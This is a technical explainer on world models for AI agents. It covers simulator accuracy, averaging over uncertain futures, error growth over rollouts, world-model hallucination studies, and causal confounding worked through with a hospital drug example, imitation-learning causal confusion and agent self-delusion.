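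The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 on the team's benchmark, compared with 54.7 for the same model without this training and 58.3 for GPT-5.4, the best outside model tested. The score averages five ratings of each prediction against the real output, so it isn't the percentage of predictions that were right. Every model did worst on web search, where none scored above 38. A simulator can't work out what is on a page by reasoning about the search engine, so it must already have the page's contents or make them up.

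An imperfect simulator can still be useful for training. A smaller model that practised in simulated office environments raised its score on a benchmark of office tasks from 47.9 to 55.0. The score did not improve when the simulator was a general language model without the special training. The gains were also smaller when the simulator lacked a detailed description of the starting state, such as which files existed.

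A later system, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), keeps the state outside the language model. Before predicting a response, the model reads a structured record of the current session, looks up rules reconstructed from real interactions, and checks what earlier steps have shown. It then submits the predicted response along with its changes to the record. A file the agent created at step 3 is therefore still on record at step 80, even if the model would otherwise have forgotten it.

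### Futures that never occur

Suppose a ball hits a post and lands one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal chance. A model trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting that the ball will land at the post. That guess is always wrong by one metre, so its average squared error is 1. Predicting "left" is right half the time and wrong by two metres the other half, so its average squared error is 2.

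This holds in general. For any guess c about an uncertain quantity y,

E[(y − c)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − c)²,

so the best guess is always the mean, E[y], even if y never takes that value. In video the mean of two futures is a blurred picture with a half-transparent ball on each side. In a latent space it can be a code that corresponds to no possible scene.

The average can also lead to a bad decision. A robot goalkeeper that relies on the average, and can cover half a metre on either side of where it stands, will stand at the post and save nothing. Moving to either side would save half the shots. The planner should score each possible future and average the scores, instead of averaging the futures and scoring the result.

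When several outcomes are possible, an agent needs a model that can produce separate futures. Language models do this by assigning a probability to each possible next word and picking one, with each later word depending on those already picked. Flow matching is trained with a squared error, so early in generation the network's output points towards an average of all the possible pictures. But it builds the picture over many small steps. If a ball could go left or right, and the partly formed picture starts to show it going left, the average then covers mainly pictures in which it goes left, so the finished picture shows one ball in one place. Different starting noise gives different futures.

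A JEPA with a deterministic predictor still has the averaging problem, although its encoder can avoid some of it by discarding unpredictable details. That works for swinging legs but not for the ball, whose direction matters even though it is unpredictable. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a version that predicts a distribution over latent states, which researchers have so far tested only on toy problems.

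### How errors grow

A model that is right 99% of the time at each step will get 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The chance falls below one half after 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% per step raises the chance for 100 steps to about 90%.

This calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk and that a mistake is never undone. The second assumption is often false in real environments. Suppose that at each step the environment multiplies any existing error by a factor L, and a model of a moving object adds a new error of 1 millimetre. After t steps the error is (Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1) millimetres, or t millimetres if L is 1.

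| Environment | L | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fade, as when a marble settles into a bowl | 0.9 | 1 cm |
| Errors persist, as when a robot counts its steps | 1 | 5 cm |
| Errors grow, as when a pole starts to topple | 1.1 | 1.2 m |

The same model can therefore predict reliably over a long rollout in one environment but become useless after a second or two in another.

The first assumption, that the risk of error is constant, usually fails because the error rate rises as the rollout goes on. Teacher forcing trains the model only on real histories. In a rollout, its input soon includes its own mistakes, such as a cup with a slightly warped handle, and it hasn't been trained to predict what follows from them.

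Designers can limit this by training the model on its own rollouts, so that it learns to recover from small mistakes. They can also make each step cover more time, as H-JEPA's upper levels do, so that the same period takes fewer steps. An agent can also carry out only the first part of a plan, observe the result and plan again, which replaces the predicted state with a real one. How far ahead an agent can safely plan also depends on how hard it searches, since a search can find plans that look good only because the model is wrong.

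### The simulation lemma

Errors in a rollout matter to a planner only to the extent that they change its estimate of how much reward a policy will earn. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh bounded that change in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), in a result they called the simulation lemma. If a model is nearly right about every step, its estimate of any policy's total reward is nearly right too, but the bound on the estimate's error grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

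One version, for a task of H steps, is

|V̂ − V| ≤ H·εᵣ + ½·H(H − 1)·εₚ·R.

- V is the total reward that the policy would earn on average in the real environment, and V̂ is the figure that the model gives for the same policy from the same start.
- εᵣ is the largest error in the model's estimate of the reward for a single step.
- εₚ is the largest error in its next-state probabilities: for any state, action and set of possible next states, the model's probability is within εₚ of the true one.
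- R is the largest possible reward for a single step, with zero as the smallest.

The proof bounds the error at each step and adds up the bounds. The model and the environment start in the same state. Their probabilities for where the agent is can differ by at most εₚ after one step, 2εₚ after two steps, and t·εₚ after t steps. This difference can change the expected reward at step t by at most t·εₚ·R. Summing over t from 0 to H − 1 gives the second term. Errors in the reward itself add at most εᵣ at each step.

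Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 point, the reward estimates are exact, and εₚ is 0.01. Over 10 steps, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.45 points out of 10. Over 100 steps, it can be wrong by up to 49.5 points out of 100, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

Real errors are often much smaller than the bound, which assumes that every mistake reduces reward as much as possible and that no mistakes cancel out. The bound is also hard to apply in practice because εₚ is a maximum over all states and actions, while a training loss is an average over the recorded data. The lemma still holds if the maximum covers only the states and actions that the policy reaches. But a new policy may reach states and actions that the data barely include, where a low training loss doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

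### Where world models hallucinate

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that world models hallucinate mainly because some states and actions are rare in their training data. By *hallucination* they mean a rollout that looks fluent but departs from what the environment would really do.

To test this they needed a model whose training data they fully controlled, so they built a dataset called MMBench2. It contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, such as walking, moving objects with a robot arm and playing arcade games, with a record of every action and reward. Each task has a simulator, so the researchers could check any prediction. They mixed good and bad behaviour, including random actions, expert play with noise added, and people using a keyboard. They trained a model of 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks,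 largely following the Dreamer 4 recipe, and held back the other ten.

The model hallucinated in three ways, each of which comes from a different part of the system.

- *Perceptual* hallucination happens in the encoder and decoder, before any prediction. Shown a maze with an unfamiliar layout, the model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
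- *Action-ignoring* hallucination happens in the dynamics model, which predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on the action. Hansen and Wang detect it by swapping in actions from other recordings. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored.
- *Scene-diverging* hallucination appears over several steps, when the rollout includes impossible events. In the game Pong, for example, the ball may jump back into play after a point. The researchers count a rollout as divergent if it is no closer to the truth than repeating its last real frame would be.

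Hansen and Wang also propose three warning signals that require neither the true outcome nor extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image and encodes that image again. If the result differs much from the original state, the prediction probably does not correspond to a scene like those in the model's training data. The second measures how much the predicted outcome changes during the later steps of turning noise into a prediction. The third repeats the prediction from different starting noise and measures how much the results disagree. The usual alternative is to train several models and compare them, which takes more compute. All three signals rise when a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the typical amount of change in the scene.

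Across 9,000 recordings the model had not trained on, each signal had a correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality. The signals also picked out tasks with hallucinations, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for diverging scenes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Other results from the same test are less favourable to the coverage explanation. The amount of motion in a scene predicted divergence with a score of 0.93, so the signals added little there. The number of training frames for a task, the crudest measure of coverage, scored only 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for divergence. These low scores may arise because a task can have many frames that all show the same few situations. But then "coverage" has to mean something subtler than the amount of data, which makes the claim harder to test.

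The disagreement signal is limited because disagreement can reflect real chance as well as ignorance. Even a perfect model would give different answers for a fair coin flip when started from different noise.

### Filling the gaps

Hansen and Wang tried two remedies. The easier one changes how often training uses each recording. The 20 best-represented tasks supplied 26% of the frames and the 20 least-represented only 0.7%, so they sampled every task equally often instead of every frame. This improved all their measures a little on familiar tasks. Rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels, roughly an 18% cut in squared error. Rollouts did not improve on the ten unfamiliar tasks, as one would expect, because resampling adds no new situations to the data.

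The other remedy was to collect new data. The researchers gathered 50 recordings, or *trajectories*, for each unfamiliar task in several ways and continued training the model on each set. In one method, the model simulated many possible action sequences, and the agent carried out the one for which the first warning signal was highest, so that the new data came from places where the model was likely to be wrong. A planner then used each retrained model to do the tasks.

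| New data for each unfamiliar task | Rollout quality (decibels better than repeating the last frame) | Task score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.28 |
| 50 trajectories with no action taken | +0.7 | 0.16 |
| 50 of random actions | +2.7 | 0.23 |
| 50 chosen by the warning signal | +3.0 | 0.33 |
| 50 of expert play | +2.8 | 0.36 |
| 50 of human play | +3.9 | 0.36 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 | 0.39 |

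An agent acting at random scored 0.12. With 50 trajectories it had chosen itself, the model reached about 90% of the score achieved with expert or human data, without help from anyone who knew the task.

The table also shows that better image predictions do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Training on random actions greatly improved the rollouts but lowered the task score from 0.28 to 0.23. Each score averages only 30 episodes, so small differences may be noise. Still, random actions seldom reach the situations that matter for success, so a model trained on them can become accurate everywhere except in those situations.

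Most of the improvement in picture quality came from retraining the encoder and decoder. Retraining only the dynamics model left rollouts about as bad as before. An encoder that another group had trained on far more varied video handled the unfamiliar tasks almost perfectly without retraining. These results are strong evidence for the coverage explanation of perceptual hallucination.

### Is it only a matter of data?

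The experiments show that better data reduce hallucination. Hansen and Wang trained only one architecture at one size, so they cannot rule out that a different design would reduce it too. They also acknowledge that the results may not carry over to models with billions of parameters or to real robots.

A model that had learned the laws of motion would not need examples of every speed. Kang and colleagues tested this in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) by training video generators on simple simulated scenes of balls that moved, fell and collided. The models were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the range of the training data. They failed outside it, and larger models and more data from the same range did not help. When the training data left out speeds in the middle of the range, the models tended to speed up or slow down a ball moving at a missing speed to match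 one they had seen. They would also change an object's shape to match a training object of the same colour. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the nearest example instead of applying a rule.

This result fits Hansen and Wang's claim about where errors occur, since the models failed where data were missing. It also suggests that data coverage matters so much because these models generalise from similar training examples. Filling gaps in the data is practical for ten simulated tasks but not for every combination of objects and speeds in the physical world.

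Video models have improved a great deal since 2024, and newer tests use models trained on huge collections of real footage, but these models still make many physical errors. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) scores eight models on 40 tasks. The best reached 57.8 out of 100, and scores varied widely between areas of physics.

*The Flip Test* (2026) reveals more about the cause. It tested models on pairs of starting images that look almost the same but lead to opposite outcomes, and counted a pair as solved only if a model predicted both correctly. Guessing each outcome at random would solve 25% of the pairs. On real scenes, the best of 11 models, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3%. On simulated pairs, which differed only in the quantity that decided the outcome, every model did worse than chance. A model can only do worse than chance here if it tends to predict the same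 outcome for both images.

Ordinary gaps in the training data do not explain this well, because the two images in a pair are nearly identical, and if one resembles the training data, so does the other. The model would need either many examples close to the tipping point or a latent state that captures the small difference. Capturing that difference depends on the observational component, so a test of this kind cannot show by itself that a model has the physical law wrong.

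*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) separates these possibilities by adapting six video generators to show a hanging object during an earthquake and measuring the object's position in millimetres. The models were trained only with flow matching, with no physics term in the loss. They learned a nonlinear law of motion well enough to follow it in new cases, even though the nonlinear part accounted for only 0.74% of the squared movement in the training data. But they failed to make the object swing when starting from a single frame. The paper concludes that a model can fail separately at reproducing a law, at inferring the state from an image, and at passing the state from one stretch of video to the next.

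A video model can therefore learn a physical law from data. Learning this law took training on the right kind of motion, which supports Hansen and Wang's emphasis on data. But a model that obeys the law and still cannot start from a single frame has a fault in how it reads or carries the state, and an engineer might never find that fault by only collecting more examples of the motion.

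## The causal component: interventions and confounding

The hospital program could predict recoveries well and still misestimate the drug's effect. A dynamics model trained on recordings can be wrong in the same way, because the reasons for the recorded actions may also have affected the results.

### Equations for causes

A *structural causal model* describes how each variable gets its value. It has four parts:

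- background variables, U, which stand for everything outside the model
- the variables that the model explains, V
- a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from other variables in V and some of the background variables
- a probability distribution over U

Three equations are enough for a hospital that uses the drug from the earlier examples. Let Z be severe illness, X receiving the drug and Y recovery, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

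- Z ← 1 if U₁ < 0.2, otherwise 0
- X ← 1 if U₂ < 0.1 + 0.8Z, otherwise 0
- Y ← 1 if U₃ < 0.9 − 0.6Z + 0.05X + 0.15XZ, otherwise 0

The background variables are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The first equation makes 20% of patients severe cases. In the second, doctors treat 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. In the third, as before, the drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones.

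The *do-operator* do(X = 1) replaces the model's second equation with X ← 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y in the altered model. Ordinary conditioning, P(y | x), keeps all the equations and selects the cases in which X happened to equal x.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the distinction between observing and intervening with a pair of dice. If the dice add up to 2, both must show one, so the difference between them is zero. If someone announces a total of 2 regardless of what the dice show, the chance that the difference is zero remains one in six.

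A *causal graph* shows the structure of the equations without the numbers. Each variable has an incoming arrow from every other variable in its equation, so the hospital's graph is Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. A dashed double-headed arrow between two variables means that they share a hidden cause. The graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which rules out a direct effect. An arrow from X to Y allows X to have an effect of any size, including none.

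Severity is a *confounder* here, a common cause of the action and its apparent result.

### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose for simplicity that the drug has no side effects, so only recovery matters. The hospital records who got the drug and who recovered, but not how ill each patient was. The results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

| | Severe | Mild | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the drug | 90 of 180 recovered | 76 of 80 recovered | 166 of 260 recovered (64%) |
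| Did not get it | 6 of 20 recovered | 648 of 720 recovered | 654 of 740 recovered (88%) |

The drug helps in both severity columns, but a program trained on the records has only the data in the last column, where the drug seems to lower recovery by 24.5 percentage points. It seems harmful there because 69% of the treated patients were severe cases, compared with 3% of the untreated ones.

A network that takes the treatment as input and learns these records perfectly will predict that 64% of patients recover with the drug and 88% without it. A planner that uses those figures to predict the results of its own actions will withhold the drug from everyone, and 78% of patients will recover. If it gave everyone the drug, 86% would recover. The planner also does worse than the doctors whose records were used for training, since 82% of their patients recovered.

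More records of the same kind would only make the 64% and 88% more precise. The usual check, testing the model on records held back from training, would favour the wrong model. The network's predictions have a mean squared error of 0.136 on new records from this hospital, whereas a model that predicted the true effects, 86% and 78%, would have an error of 0.157.

To get the right answer, start by splitting the recorded rate by severity:

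P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The interventional rate splits in the same way, into P(y | do(x), z) weighted by P(z | do(x)). Two facts about the equations simplify it. Severity does not depend on the drug, so setting X leaves the share of severe cases unchanged, and P(z | do(x)) is just P(z). And among patients of equal severity, the doctors' choice depended only on U₂, which has no influence on recovery. Within each severity group, then, the recorded recovery rates are the true effects, and

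P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

This is the *back-door adjustment*. It differs from the recorded rate only in weighting severe and mild patients by their shares of the whole population instead of their shares among the treated. Giving everyone the drug yields 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 95% = 86%, and giving it to no one yields 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 90% = 78%.

Back-door adjustment is named after paths in the causal graph that run from the action X to the result Y but begin with an arrow pointing into X, as in X ← Z → Y. The adjustment is valid if the chosen variables block every such path and none of them is an effect of the action. Adjusting for more variables can make the estimate worse. For example, adjusting for the level of the drug in a patient's blood would remove some of the effect that the program is trying to measure.

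Confounding can also make a harmful drug look good. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, natural resistance to a disease affects both whether patients survive and, through a symptom, whether doctors give them the drug. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated patients. But 25% would survive if everyone got the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. A program therefore can't correct for confounding by assuming that it always biases the records in the same direction.

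### What the records leave open

The adjustment worked because it used severity, which the hospital did not record. Without severity, the hospital's records are consistent with more than one account of the drug's effect.

Suppose a hidden trait determines both whether a patient gets the drug and whether the patient recovers, and the drug itself has no effect. In 16.6% of people the trait leads to treatment and recovery, in 9.4% to treatment without recovery, in 65.4% to recovery without treatment, and in 8.6% to neither. This hospital would produce the same records as the first one, but 82% of its patients would recover whatever a program did.

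Bareinboim and colleagues use this construction to prove that for any structural causal model, there is another that gives the same probabilities for all passive observations but different results for some intervention. Even a complete lack of correlation doesn't show that a treatment has no effect. In one of their examples, half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover, but treating everyone would raise recovery to 75%, because a quarter of the population goes untreated and would recover only with treatment.

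*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that answering a question at any level of Pearl's hierarchy (seeing, doing and imagining) requires information from that level or a higher one. The *causal hierarchy theorem* makes this precise: seeing never fully determines doing, and doing almost never determines imagining. "Almost never" means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of making two levels coincide. Randomised trials therefore do not usually settle what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment.

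*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how many more bits it takes to specify the effects of interventions for someone who already knows all the observational probabilities. This number can be large. For some simple systems of n yes-or-no variables, it grows in proportion to n², as does the number of pairs of variables.

Despite the theorem, researchers can still learn effects from records if they rule out some causal models in advance, sometimes using expert knowledge, as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains. The back-door calculation, for example, relied on the assumption that severity was the only common cause of treatment and recovery. The records alone cannot confirm such an assumption.

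### When a world model learns effects

A dynamics model that takes the state and action as inputs has the same problem as the hospital program. From logged data, it learns p(s′ | s, a), which equals the interventional distribution p(s′ | s, do(a)) if nothing outside s influences both the choice of action and the next state. The logs must also include each action in each relevant state, but meeting this requirement doesn't rule out confounding. The hospital's records included plenty of treated and untreated patients, and the program still drew the wrong conclusion from them.

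An agent's own experience usually meets the first condition. If its policy chose each action from the history h plus an independent random number, then

p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | h, do(a)),

because h includes everything that could have influenced both the action and the result. But the model must condition on everything that the policy used. Suppose that an early version of a robot slowed down whenever a warning light came on, and that engineers later trained an encoder that discards the light. The light then becomes a hidden confounder in the robot's own data. Slowing down may seem to cause the trouble that the light warned of.

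Records of other agents are riskier. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) identifies human demonstrations, older control systems and robots with better sensors as sources of hidden confounding. In the main example, the demonstrator was a simulated one-legged hopping robot with 11 readings of its own state, and the learner had all of them except the angle of the thigh joint. When the learner practised without that reading, it scored less than half as much as an agent with all 11. Applying a standard offline method to the demonstrator's data did not solve the problem. Part of the gap in scores comes from the missing sensor itself, so the size of the gap does not measure the confounding.

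Confounding can make actions with very different effects look equally good in logged data. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a shop in which a hidden factor affects the manager's orders, the day's profit and the next day's stock. In the logs, the chance of a profit is 10% for every combination of stock level and order, so a planner has no reason to prefer one order to another. But an agent that set the orders itself would make a profit on 82% of days under one simple rule and on 18% under the opposite rule. The logged dynamics are also misleading. When the shelves are empty and nobody orders, the chance of full shelves the next day is 10% in the logs, but it would be 82% if the agent intervened to order nothing. The shop is artificial, but it satisfies the Markov property both in the logs and under intervention, so checking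 for that property would not reveal the problem.

Conversely, a model that predicts every effect correctly may still mispredict the logs, because the logs also depend on the manager's habits.

The error caused by confounding can grow over a rollout. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) simulates a nine-hour stay in intensive care. Patients moved between four states of health, from stable to critical, and a doctor chose one of three intensities of treatment. The doctor also knew whether each patient was frail, but the data left this out. A model trained directly on the data predicted one step well, but its error grew quickly over later steps and stayed large, which a test of one-step accuracy would not have shown.

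### Copying the wrong cue

In *imitation learning*, a system learns a policy by predicting what an expert does. The system needs no explicit model of effects, but it can still confuse the causes of the expert's actions with things that accompany them. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this *causal confusion*. The standard example, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells, is a car whose camera shows both the road and a brake light on the dashboard. The light is on whenever the expert is braking, so it predicts braking at the next moment well. The imitator learns to brake when the light is already on and may fail to brake for a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues found in simulated tasks that giving an imitator the expert's previous action as an extra input could make it perform worse, even though it predicted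 the expert better.

A policy can easily learn this mistake from ordinary driving data. A 30-second wait at a traffic light, recorded ten times a second, gives 300 moments at which the policy has to predict whether the car moves. The rule "stay stopped if already stopped" is right for 299 of them, but a car that followed it would never start moving again after a stop.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several examples of the problem. Driving policies that receive their own speed as input learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and policies that receive past observations learn to repeat their last action. Robot policies learn associations with distracting objects in demonstrations, or base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Many vision-language-action models barely react when the wording of the command changes.

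*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) reports that the performance of ACT, a common method, dropped drastically after a mild change to the robot's surroundings. The policy had learned to choose its movements based on the surroundings as well as the target.

A sensor can mislead an imitator even if it carries useful information. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot in a windy maze. The imitator could not observe which way its body faced but had a compass that the wind disturbed. Policies that used the compass did not separate the wind's influence from the robot's heading, and turned into walls when the wind changed direction. A method that accounted for the causal structure ignored the compass and learned to navigate from position, joint angles and velocities. A humanoid robot with a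 vibration sensor had the same problem and stumbled when a tremor changed direction.

Some researchers blame covariate shift instead of causal confusion. They argue that the imitator's small errors take it into situations the expert never reached, where it has no examples to follow and its inputs reflect its own earlier errors. The two accounts overlap in practice. In the brake-light example, the camera image shows the road, so the policy has enough information to choose correctly but relies on the wrong part of the image, whereas the hospital data lacked the necessary information. Both accounts support the general remedy of letting the imitator act and asking the expert what to do in the situations it reaches.

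Asking an expert takes a lot of effort. Fixes that take less include *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where human demonstrators were looking to steer the policy towards what mattered. This relies on people looking at the things that guide their decisions. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, nobody has shown that a fix for one version of causal confusion works for another. The paper also describes a case where a network can reproduce part of its target exactly by copying its input, a problem that more data of the same kind cannot fix.

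### What each remedy assumes

The hospital example allows a direct comparison, because the drug's true effect is known to be +8 percentage points.

| Method | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the raw records | −24.5 | No common cause of treatment and recovery |
| Record severity and adjust for it | +8 | Severity blocks every back-door path |
| Adjust for a test result as if it were severity | −11.4 | The test makes no errors |
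| Correct for the test's known error rates | +8 | The rates are right, and do not depend on treatment or recovery once severity is fixed |
| Choose treatment at random | +8 | The patients in the trial resemble later ones |
| Calculate bounds | between −74.8 and +25.2 | None about how the doctors chose |

When the confounder is known, the simplest remedy is to record it. This still requires both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If the doctors had treated every severe case, the records would contain no evidence of how severely ill patients fare without the drug.

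The rows on test results are for a case where the hospital kept the result of the test from the earlier examples and doctors chose treatments from their own examinations. The test flags 80% of severe cases and 5% of mild ones, so its result is a *proxy*, an imperfect sign of the confounder. Adjusting for it directly removes about two-fifths of the bias, but the drug still looks harmful.

The test's error rates make it possible to do better. Among 10,000 patients, 1,660 get the drug and recover, and 758 of those had tested positive. If s of the 1,660 were severe cases, then

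0.8s + 0.05(1,660 − s) = 758,

so s is 900. Repeating this for the other combinations of treatment and recovery rebuilds the missing columns of the table, and the back-door adjustment then gives +8. Solving for s means dividing by 0.75, the difference between the two rates. A test that flagged severe and mild patients equally often would make that difference zero, and no amount of data would then help.

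Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use a version of this idea that does not require known error rates. Their proxies are the patient's previous and current observations, and matrices replace the single number 0.75. The matrices must be invertible, which means the observations must carry enough information to distinguish the hidden possibilities. The hidden factor must also persist from one step to the next, because otherwise an earlier observation would not help determine its present value.

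The corrected model made smaller rollout errors than the uncorrected one from the second step onwards, and the policy learned with it earned about 1.4% more reward. This is modest support from a single simulation, which the theorem behind the method does not cover. The simulation has eight combinations of health and frailty but only four possible observations, so one of the matrices that the theorem inverts is not square and has no inverse. The method also corrects only the reward. Its transition model still weights frail and robust patients by how often the doctor gave each group a given treatment, the same weighting that produced the misleading 64%.

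Randomising the action removes the arrow from the confounder to the action, so it prevents confounding even by variables that nobody has thought of. A trial with 730 patients in each group would measure the drug's effect with a standard error of about 2 percentage points, enough to detect a difference of 8. But about 58 patients in the untreated group who would have recovered with the drug would not recover.

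Adding some randomness to existing behaviour is easier but may not be enough. If a coin flip replaced half of the doctors' decisions and the program pooled all the records, the drug would still seem to lower recovery by 5.8 points. The records would have to mark which decisions were random so that the program could use only those.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) trained world models on recordings of two to four simulated agents that had to coordinate, for example to pass each other in a narrow space. It replaced a fraction of the agents' choices with random ones, and models trained with more randomness were more accurate about the environment. When the agents later behaved adversarially, the added randomness cut the error by up to a factor of 100. In this environment, the agents' hidden intentions influence their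 actions but do not directly affect what happens next, so a model that has the state and everyone's actions needs only enough variety in the data. In the hospital example, hidden severity affects recovery directly, so variety alone does not remove the bias.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether it helps to give a model an explicit causal graph learned from the data. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better graphs were more accurate, but only because data with more randomness produced both better graphs and higher accuracy. At a fixed level of randomness, the link disappeared, and a model without a graph did as well as one with a graph. The graph did help when the agents had only a partial view or the layout changed, and a corrupted graph was worse than none. How the data were collected seems to matter more than whether the network has a causal structure built in.

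An agent that can act may run its own experiments. Because it chooses the actions, it can base each choice only on information it has recorded. But it may have to take poor or dangerous actions to learn that they are bad, and some of these actions cannot be undone. An agent may also mistake its own action for evidence about the hidden state, as if an expert had chosen it.

Bounds are useful when nobody can measure the confounder or run an experiment. In the hospital records, 16.6% of all patients got the drug and recovered. Nobody knows how the 74% who did not get the drug would have fared with it, so the recovery rate if everyone got it must lie between 16.6% and 90.6%. By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody got it must lie between 65.4% and 91.4%. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show whether the drug helps.

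Bounds can still guide learning. Juliani and colleagues compute an optimistic estimate of how good each state could be. They use the logged results for the recorded actions and assume the best possible outcome for the share of cases in which the demonstrator did something else. While the agent practises in the real environment, it gets a bonus for moving towards states with high estimates. Because of its form, the bonus cannot change which policy is best, though a poor estimate may slow learning. In a set of simulated robot tasks, this worked better than practising without a bonus or using estimates that ignored confounding. The exact equation guarantees an upper bound, but the neural version needed for robots loses that guarantee because it replaces some of the equation's maximums with averages or local estimates.

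### Can passive data teach causes?

A system trained only on text and video can learn something about what actions do, because text and video contain records of interventions. A medical paper may report that researchers assigned a drug at random and that 86% of patients recovered with it and 78% without it. A language model can learn those figures by predicting the next word. The hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because the data describe an experiment, even though the model learned from them passively. The description of how patients got the drug is essential, because without it the same numbers could have come from ordinary hospital records.

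Passive data can also teach a method of finding causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate recordings of an expert who experimented on variables to find out which affected which, then used the answer to reach a goal. The agents never experimented during training, but when allowed to act, they discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data.

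Lampinen and colleagues also found that a language model trained only to predict text could apply an experimental strategy to new cases after seeing a few examples with explanations and reasoning in its prompt. In a harder visual environment, explanations helped agents generalise correctly even when the relevant features were perfectly confounded in the training data. An explanation can identify which feature is responsible when the observations are not enough to do so.

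Later tests exposed weaknesses in language models' causal reasoning. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues asked models whether a causal claim followed from a list of correlations, and most did little better than chance. Extra training helped, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models an experiment from developmental psychology, in which some objects switch on a machine. The models were good at finding the rule when any one of those objects was enough, but struggled when the machine needed two at once, even if the evidence was just as strong. Human adults have a similar bias. Making the models list possible rules and eliminate them one by one reduced the models' bias.

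Newer models have surpassed the ones tested here, so these results are a poor guide to what language models can do now. Many current models also train on the outcomes of their own actions, so their data is less passive. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that passive training rules out causal knowledge.

Learning how to experiment does not correct a model trained on records with an unknown confounder. The system still has to carry out the experiment, or find a report of one that applies to its own situation. If the hospital program has only the two recovery rates and is not allowed to randomise treatment, even a perfect reasoner could conclude only that the drug might help or harm.

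## Agents that mistake their own actions for evidence

In the hospital's records, 69% of the patients who got the drug were severe cases, because the doctors could see how ill each patient was. Suppose a program learns to imitate those doctors from records that leave out severity. The doctors treated 26% of patients, so the program treats a random 26%. If it then takes its own decision to treat a patient as evidence of severity, as it would a doctor's, it will estimate a 69% chance that the patient is severely ill. The correct estimate is still 20%, the rate among all patients, because the program chose whom to treat at random.

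*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake *self-delusion*. It can arise when a model that learned to predict an expert's behaviour acts in the expert's place without seeing a fact the expert relied on.

### The prize and the frog

In the smallest example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog, and either box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model trains on recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. Here θ is the box with the prize, a is the box opened, and o is its contents.

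The model predicts the expert's choice as well as anyone could, giving each box a 50% chance. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and this prediction is always right.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It samples an action from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and picks box 1. It then predicts the contents as before. In the recordings, the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same for box 2, but whichever box it picks will contain a frog half the time.

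The mistake is in how the model updates its belief about θ. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the sum over both boxes gives the probabilities.)

| Own action treated as an observation | Own action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|
| P(θ ∣ a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a ∣ θ) · P(o ∣ θ, a) | P(θ ∣ do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o ∣ θ, a) |

The term that drops out is P(a | θ), the chance that the expert would open box a if the prize were in box θ. When the expert chooses, this term contains all the useful information. When the model chooses at random, its pick is equally likely wherever the prize is, so it gives no information about θ.

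Before the box is open, there is no o, and the last factor is absent. After a pick of box 1, the left-hand formula gives ½ × 1 for box 1 and ½ × 0 for box 2, so the model is certain that the prize is in box 1. The right-hand formula leaves both at ½. The chance of winning is then

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

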